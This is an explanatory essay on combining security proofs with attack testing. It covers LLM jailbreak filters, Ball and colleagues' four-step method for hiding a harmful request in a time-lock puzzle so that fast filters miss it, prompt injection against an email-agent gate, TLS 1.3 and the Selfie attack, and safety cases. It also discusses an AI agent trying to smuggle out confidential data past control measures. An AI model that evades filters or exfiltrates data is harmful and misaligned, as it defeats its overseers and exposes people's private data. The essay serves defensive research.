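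SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in the same year, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack string stops working once k of its characters have changed. Suppose the string makes up half of a 200-character prompt, k is 5, and the defence changes 20 characters in each copy. On average, ten of the changes fall within the string, and the chance of fewer than five is below 1%, so the attack fails in nearly every copy.

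The proof for smoothed image classifiers holds for any alteration within the certified distance. SmoothLLM's proof assumes that changing a few characters makes the attack fail, and attackers can choose attacks for which this isn't true. The meaningless strings that early attack algorithms produced often do fail this way, but an attack in ordinary sentences can survive a few typing errors. Neither proof helps much against prompt injection, because an instruction to forward a document may be harmless when it comes from the user, so a filter would need information about who wrote it.

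### What no fast filter can catch

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, every filter much faster than the model lets some harmful prompts through. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard example, the solver must find the remainder when 2^(2^t) is divided by N, the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can shorten the exponent first. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square a number t times in a row, and extra computers don't help.

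The attack on the filter has four steps:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that looks like random bits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker gives it the puzzle's bits instead, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
3. The model works out from the words which bits produced them, solves the puzzle, and answers the hidden request.
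4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it could still tell these prompts from innocent ones, it would break the puzzle's security.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle, and that the filter is much faster than the model. It also needs a model built to decode the puzzles, which Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. They also prove results that hold even against slower filters, but these require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or to have a public key that the attacker uses. For output filters, they show that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, under a suitably chosen definition of harm.

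Ball and colleagues' theorems support the conclusion that nobody can prove a fast external filter works for every model. This is narrower than their own conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, because a filter may still work well for a particular model that wasn't designed to defeat it. Ball and colleagues reply that artificial weaknesses have led to real attacks before, and the false proofs of 2025, based on a trick from 1998, are an example. CaMeL and FIDES largely avoid these limits because they check where data came from and where it is going, without having to recognise harmful text.

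### Proving whole AI systems safe

CaMeL can ensure that a document goes only to a permitted address, but not that sending it does no harm. Some researchers want proofs that cover the harm too. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proofs are the only way to control an AI system much more capable than people. The system could find the proof itself, because people would need to trust only the simple program that checks it. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a general version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with three parts:

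- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that it fails with at most a certain probability.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only if the world model is accurate. He expected that nobody could build an accurate model for the most serious dangers. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require modeling what it could do inside a human body. Even with perfect equations, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. He also doubted that AI would improve verification dramatically before the dangers arrived.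 A proof about a program applies to every copy, but someone has to inspect each physical machine to confirm that it matches its model.

Proponents reply that a world model can be cautious instead of complete. Bridge engineers, for example, assume a load heavier than any they expect, so they don't need to predict the path of every vehicle. A monitor can also switch the AI system to a safe fallback when events stop matching the model. Designers can also choose rules that are easier to check. A DNA synthesiser could make only sequences that an authorised laboratory has approved, so nobody would have to prove anything about human biology.

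The last reply is the most practical, but it changes what is proved. The proof would now show that the machine obeys the approval list, and people would have to judge whether the list is safe, as they judge CaMeL's policies. The monitor helps only with failures it can observe. Dickson's concern about false assumptions is also realistic. In 2026, AI companies discovered that test environments they had believed to be isolated were not.

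In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed using a "Scientist AI", which explains the world without pursuing goals, as a guard over more capable agents. Ball and colleagues object that their theorems apply to this guard too, and that if it has to be as intelligent as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would still use the agent. Guaranteed safe AI avoids the theorem about outputs by requiring a proof for every system instead of trying to recognise harmful ones. But such a proof needs a specification of harm that a computer can check, which the theorem assumes nobody has.

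Dickson's doubt about how much AI would help looks weaker now than in 2024, at least for software. AI systems have since written millions of lines of machine-checked proof about Signal's code and widely used libraries. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, describes a separate project to verify Signal's code, in which people write the specifications, AI agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks them. The project's tools also list every step that is assumed rather than proved, with the reason. Dickson never disputed proofs about software, and these proofs don't make it any easier to model a human body or define harm.

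## How should proofs and attack tests be combined?

Cryptographers have argued for two decades about how much a security proof is worth. In *Another Look at “Provable Security”*, Koblitz and Menezes (2004) claimed that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often leads to confusing and misleading papers. In a later survey, they object to the word "proof" because outsiders take a proved theorem as certain and expect its proof to be too technical to read. As a result, people may stop studying a protocol when they should be trying to break it.

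Koblitz and Menezes think proofs are useful because writing one forces designers to be precise, and a step that they cannot prove may mark a point of attack. But changing a protocol to suit its proof can weaken it. One of their examples is HMQV, Hugo Krawczyk's variant of an older method for agreeing on keys. The older method checked incoming public keys to stop a known attack. Krawczyk dropped the check because his proof did not seem to need it. The proof turned out to have flaws, and the attack worked on some versions of HMQV.

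The theorist Oded Goldreich (2006) replied angrily in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, calling the critique "reactionary" and arguing that rigorous analysis matters more in cryptography than in any other discipline. Most engineers plan for normal conditions, or for faults they have seen or can imagine. An attacker studies the finished design and looks for conditions the designer did not expect, so the designer's intuition is a poor guide. Goldreich would therefore assume nothing about attackers except their computing power. He dislikes the term "provable security" too, but only because he thinks nobody should call a system secure without a proof, which makes "provable" redundant.

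This is a strong argument against relying on intuition, but designers also use intuition when they choose the security game. Attackers of SSH and Wi-Fi succeeded by doing things that the games left out.

In *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, Damgård responds to the complaint that many reductions are too loose to be useful. He agrees that a loose reduction does not help anyone choose a key size, but it does show that the design has no shortcut around the hard problem. Bleichenbacher's attack was such a shortcut, because it read messages without breaking RSA. Even a loose reduction to RSA would have ruled it out, but only if the game gave the attacker the server's error messages. OAEP had a reduction, and Manger still found a shortcut through errors that its game did not include.

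Damgård also defends designers who complicate a system to make a proof work. Suppose an attacker records all the encrypted traffic on a network and then breaks into one computer after another, choosing each based on what the last one revealed. When Damgård wrote, nobody had proved that ordinary public-key encryption limits this attacker to the messages sent to those computers, though it seems obvious because every computer has its own key. A more elaborate kind of encryption had a proof, but it needed extra communication and new keys for every message. Damgård doesn't object to people using the ordinary kind, as long as they understand that an undiscovered attack may exist.

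Rogaway concedes more to the critics in his history of his own work. In 1997 he and his colleagues defined secure encryption as protecting privacy only, and it did not occur to them that they had a choice. But users, including the designers of Kerberos, assumed that encryption would also reject altered messages. Between 2000 and 2006 Rogaway and his colleagues developed a definition of authenticated encryption, which requires schemes to reject altered messages and uses a nonce in place of random bits. TLS 1.3, the current version, allows only schemes of this type. Rogaway sees definitions as human choices, so people can make them badly and later improve them.

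All five writers accept that security theorems are conditional. They disagree mainly about what to do when a proof conflicts with an experienced designer's intuition. HMQV suggests a sensible rule: if a proof implies that a safeguard is unnecessary, someone should attack the system without it before the designers remove it.

### Fine print and side effects

Machine-checked proofs about software raise the same problem on a larger scale. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, compare the assumptions of such proofs to the fine print of an insurance policy. Their main example is seL4, an operating system core with a machine-checked proof that its code is correct. A 2018 Google search found over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project states on its website that the proofs do not guarantee this. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher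 in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

In 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, a team finished a proof that seL4 prevents programs in separate partitions from passing information to each other. They warned in their paper that the proof might miss a part of the processor that seL4 never reads. This warning showed where to look, and Anna Lyons found such a part within a month after they wrote it. The processor kept a small piece of state that seL4 did not clear when it switched between programs, so one program could have used it to signal to another.

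A proof can also require changes to the system. The seL4 proof applies only if operators disable the mechanism that lets devices interrupt a program, but many operators need that mechanism. In 2018 Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that they could prove it secure with standard techniques. Their proof does not show whether the original protocol, which users run, has a weakness that the extra message would fix.

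Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three kinds of assumption, and each calls for a different response:

- Environmental assumptions concern things the operator controls, such as whether interrupts are off. The operator can enforce these.
- Attacker assumptions concern what the attacker can see and do. Testers can challenge these by attacking with more access than the proof allows.
- Domain assumptions concern the world outside anyone's control, such as whether hardware works as specified. In many memory chips it does not, because reading one row of memory repeatedly can change bits in its neighbours.

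### TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3 is a good test of the positions in this dispute, because researchers analysed the protocol while they could still change it. Bhargavan's *Verifying Real-World Security Protocols* lists 13 attacks between 2011 and 2016 on earlier versions of TLS and their implementations. In one, Logjam, an attacker between browser and server deleted the strong options from the browser's list of supported settings. The two sides then settled on a 512-bit key exchange, which many servers still offered for compatibility and which the attacker could break.

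Researchers proved the security of several drafts of TLS 1.3, some by hand and some with computers, and its designers changed the protocol to make the analysis easier. Bhargavan describes how he and his colleagues used ProVerif, a tool that searches a protocol design for attacks. They modelled TLS 1.3 together with TLS 1.2, since many servers support both, and asked whether messages stay secret. ProVerif returned a counterexample in which the attacker had the server's private key. They excluded that case, and it returned another in which the encryption algorithm was weak. After several rounds it found no more, and the excluded cases had become the conditions of the theorem. Provided the server's key is safe, messages are secret if

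- the connection uses no weak encryption algorithm and no weak key exchange,
- the server never uses a weak hash function for signing, on any connection, and
- the server never takes part in the old RSA key exchange of TLS 1.2, on any connection.

An operator could easily overlook the last two, because they depend on how the server treats other visitors. Here the search for a proof also served as attack testing, and it produced a list of features for operators to turn off.

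Researchers also used such tools to find flaws in time to fix them. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues discovered that an attacker could impersonate a client under a proposed extension to draft 10. The final design prevents this attack.

### The Selfie attack

In 2019 Drucker and Gueron, in *Selfie*, described an attack that all these analyses had missed. TLS 1.3 lets two computers that already share a secret key identify each other by that key instead of by certificates. Suppose A and B share a key, and A can act as both client and server:

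1. A opens a connection to B.
2. An attacker on the network intercepts A's message and sends it back to A.
3. A's server software sees that the sender knows the key, and replies.
4. The attacker returns the reply to A's client software, which concludes that B has answered.

The attacker never learns the key and cannot read anything, but A is now connected to itself and treats the connection as one to B. If A sent B a command to delete its old backups, A would delete its own. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation.

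*Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (Kobeissi, 2019) explains how Kobeissi and his co-authors overlooked the Selfie attack. One of their models counted authentication as correct whenever both sides knew the key, even if the client had authenticated to itself. The other excluded the attack by assuming that each key belonged to exactly one client and one server, which the standard did not require.

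*Importing External Pre-Shared Keys (PSKs) for TLS 1.3* (Benjamin and Wood, 2022) states the assumption and proposes deriving a separate key for each pair of roles, such as "A as client, B as server", to fix the problem. *On the Concrete Security of TLS 1.3 PSK Mode* (Davis, Diemert and colleagues) later gave the first tight proofs for these handshakes, but a tighter bound does not reveal a case missing from the definition.

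Kobeissi considers Selfie's practical impact very small, since clients rarely need to connect to themselves and the confused connection would normally collapse. This seems right for web browsers, but less so for the networks Drucker and Gueron had in mind, in which every computer is both client and server. In 2024 internet engineers were still discussing how to avoid the attack in RADIUS, a protocol for controlling access to networks (*Selfie Attack on TLS-PSK*). IETF's *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* treats Selfie as a special case of a wider problem, which is that if several computers share one key, an attacker can redirect a connection from one of them to another.

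Kobeissi suggests that formal analysis may be why attackers of TLS 1.3's design have had to resort to such unusual situations. This is plausible, though the designers also removed many old features, which would have helped without any proof. Testers could easily have found Selfie, because attacks that reflect a message back to its sender were already well known and a tester only had to connect a computer to itself.

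### A combined procedure

These cases suggest the following procedure for a system with a proof:

1. State the theorem in one sentence and list its conditions, including any that appear only in a definition or a model. The assumptions that Selfie and Terrapin exploited were in such places.
2. Enforce every condition that can be enforced.
3. For each condition, write down the evidence for it, an attack that would show it to be false, and the access and budget the attacker gets.
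4. Plant a known fault and check that the attack finds it.
5. Run the attacks, and record the ones that fail as well as the ones that succeed.
6. After any change to the system, repeat the tests that the change could affect.

As an invented example, suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to answer its email. As in CaMeL, ordinary software outside the language model labels each piece of data with the people who may read it. A program called the gate checks every outgoing email. The clinic's engineers have a machine-checked proof of this rule:

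> Whatever the language model writes, the gate releases an email only if every recipient may read everything that went into it.

Because the rule covers anything the model might write, testers can replace the model with their own program and have it request whatever they like, instead of searching for a prompt injection that works. This lets them test against the most powerful attacker the theorem allows, with almost no effort.

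| Condition | Evidence | Attack that would refute it | Access and budget | What a failed attack shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient record has the right label | Review of the import software | Send in fake records by every route and check their labels; check 3,000 random real records by hand | Staff account, one week | Few records are mislabelled, and the routes tried are sound |
| Data can leave only through the gate | Firewall settings | Try to send out a marked text through calendar invitations, web links and every other tool | Control of all model output, two weeks | The tools and settings tried have no obvious exit |
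| The running gate is the one in the proof | Proofs rerun for every release | Send the live gate requests it must refuse | Source code and test server, one day | No gross mismatch |
| The software and hardware under the gate work | Years of use elsewhere | Fuzz the software that reads incoming email | Source code, one week of computing | The inputs tried do no visible harm |
| Outsiders learn nothing from whether or when the agent replies | None | Guess a secret from the timing of replies | Ordinary email account, 1,000 trials | This attacker learns little per email |
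| The rule covers what the clinic means by a leak | Review by staff | Cause a leak without breaking the rule | Full documentation, two days | Very little |

Two of these rows show how much can still be wrong after an attack fails. If none of the 3,000 random records is mislabelled, the share of mislabelled records is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. In a clinic with 200,000 records, up to 200 could still have the wrong label, and an attacker may need only one. The fake records are meant to catch systematic errors, such as a scanner whose files arrive without labels.

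For the timing test, the testers flip a coin to decide whether a fictional patient has an appointment. A colleague emails the agent from outside and guesses the answer from how long the reply takes. Suppose 520 of 1,000 guesses are right. Random guessing does at least this well about one time in nine, so the test has found no leak. But the true success rate could be as high as 54.6%. If it were, and the errors were independent, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails about the same secret and chose the more common guess would be right 99.8% of the time. The clinic should therefore limit how many emails the agent answers from one sender.

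Something like Selfie would appear in the last row. For instance, a caller might persuade a receptionist to add an address to a patient's list of permitted readers. The gate would then send the records to the caller, as the theorem allows. The best people to look for such cases are those who did not write the rule, because its authors would probably overlook the same things again.

If the clinic has little money, it should start with the last two rows, where the evidence is weakest and the attacks are cheap. It can skip attacks on the gate's logic as long as someone reruns the proof, a step that had been missed for parts of libcrux. The row about underlying software still matters, because the worst bug found when testing lean-zip was in the runtime. The clinic also has to test whether prompt injection can make the agent cause harms the rule doesn't cover, such as telling a patient the wrong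 dose.

### Retesting and null results

Murray and van Oorschot call proofs brittle because changing one line of code can invalidate much of the reasoning. The clinic must therefore rerun its proofs after every change to the gate. Adding a tool for video calls could create a new exit, and accepting a new file format could lose labels. But the clinic can replace the language model without redoing the proof, since the rule holds for any model. It would only need to repeat the tests of timing and of harms the rule doesn't cover.

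Reporting failed attacks well matters just as much. Murray and van Oorschot point out that fuzzing that finds no bugs protects users only if the program never enters a state that the fuzzing didn't reach, which is almost never true of a large program. "No vulnerabilities found" is therefore close to meaningless. A useful report would state, for example, that two testers with full control of the model's output spent two weeks on nine tools, found both exits that a colleague had planted, and found no others. If they had missed a planted exit, readers would know to trust the result less.

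A company could also commission five tests and publish only the one that found nothing. Publishing a cryptographic hash of each test plan in advance would make this harder. The hash doesn't reveal the plan, but it lets anyone check later that nobody altered the plan. According to its *About this dashboard*, Anthropic already does this for software vulnerabilities, publishing a hash of each finding before it reveals the details and never removing a hash from the list.

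### What it costs

Bhargavan estimated in 2018 that checking a whole protocol design with an automated tool takes weeks, a cryptographer's proof of its core takes months, and verified code takes years. These estimates suggest funding the three in that order. The automated check is worth its cost for almost any new protocol. Verified code has made sense mainly for small, rarely changed programs that many people rely on, although AI systems are now reducing its cost.

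Each bug that attack testing finds creates work for someone else, so testing saves less effort than it seems to. Anthropic's dashboard shows this work piling up as AI models search open-source software for vulnerabilities. By 2 November 2026, the models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects, including 3,225 that it sent without an outside review. It knew of patches for 629 of the reported vulnerabilities, or about 12%.

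That share will probably rise, because patches take time and many reports are recent. Some of the unreviewed reports may also be false alarms. Still, these projects receive reports much faster than they fix bugs, so finding more bugs one at a time would do little for their users in the short run.

About two thirds of the publicly numbered vulnerabilities on the dashboard are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. The published list is not a random sample, so the true share may differ, but the figure is a good argument for eliminating whole classes of bug by proof. Proving that a program has no memory errors, or rewriting it in a language that prevents them, removes the need to find, report and patch each one. The remaining third includes some of the most serious flaws, such as one that let an attacker forge certificates for any website and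 one that gave strangers administrator access to a chat server. A proof of memory safety would not have ruled out either, so testers would still have to look for such flaws.

### Safety cases

The clinic's table lists evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to use. Engineers in other industries make such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and the UK AI Security Institute has promoted them for AI since 2024.

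A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "the agent will leak patient data less than once in ten years". Its authors divide this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. In the clinic's case, the proof would support the claim about the gate, the random sample would support the claim about labels, and the attack tests would support the claims about exits and timing. The authors must also argue that the smaller claims together establish the main one. The table does not include this argument. A reviewer checking the argument could notice that nobody has considered who may edit the list of permitted readers.

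In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues at the institute and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sketched a safety case for a similar problem, arguing that an AI agent working inside a company would not smuggle out confidential data even if it were trying to. Their main evidence comes from a test in which a red team builds models to steal the data. The argument also depends on three claims: that the red team's models are at least as good at stealing data as the real agent, that the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test, and that the developers extrapolate cautiously from the results.

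None of these claims is a theorem, so each could be false. With a proof like the clinic's, the argument would depend much less on how capable the red team's models are, because the gate's rule holds whatever the model writes. The proof would not help with the second claim, since someone could still misconfigure the real system. The clinic also has to decide how many leaks are acceptable, because no proof or test can determine that, and preferably before it sees the test results, so that it is not tempted to choose a figure the agent already meets.
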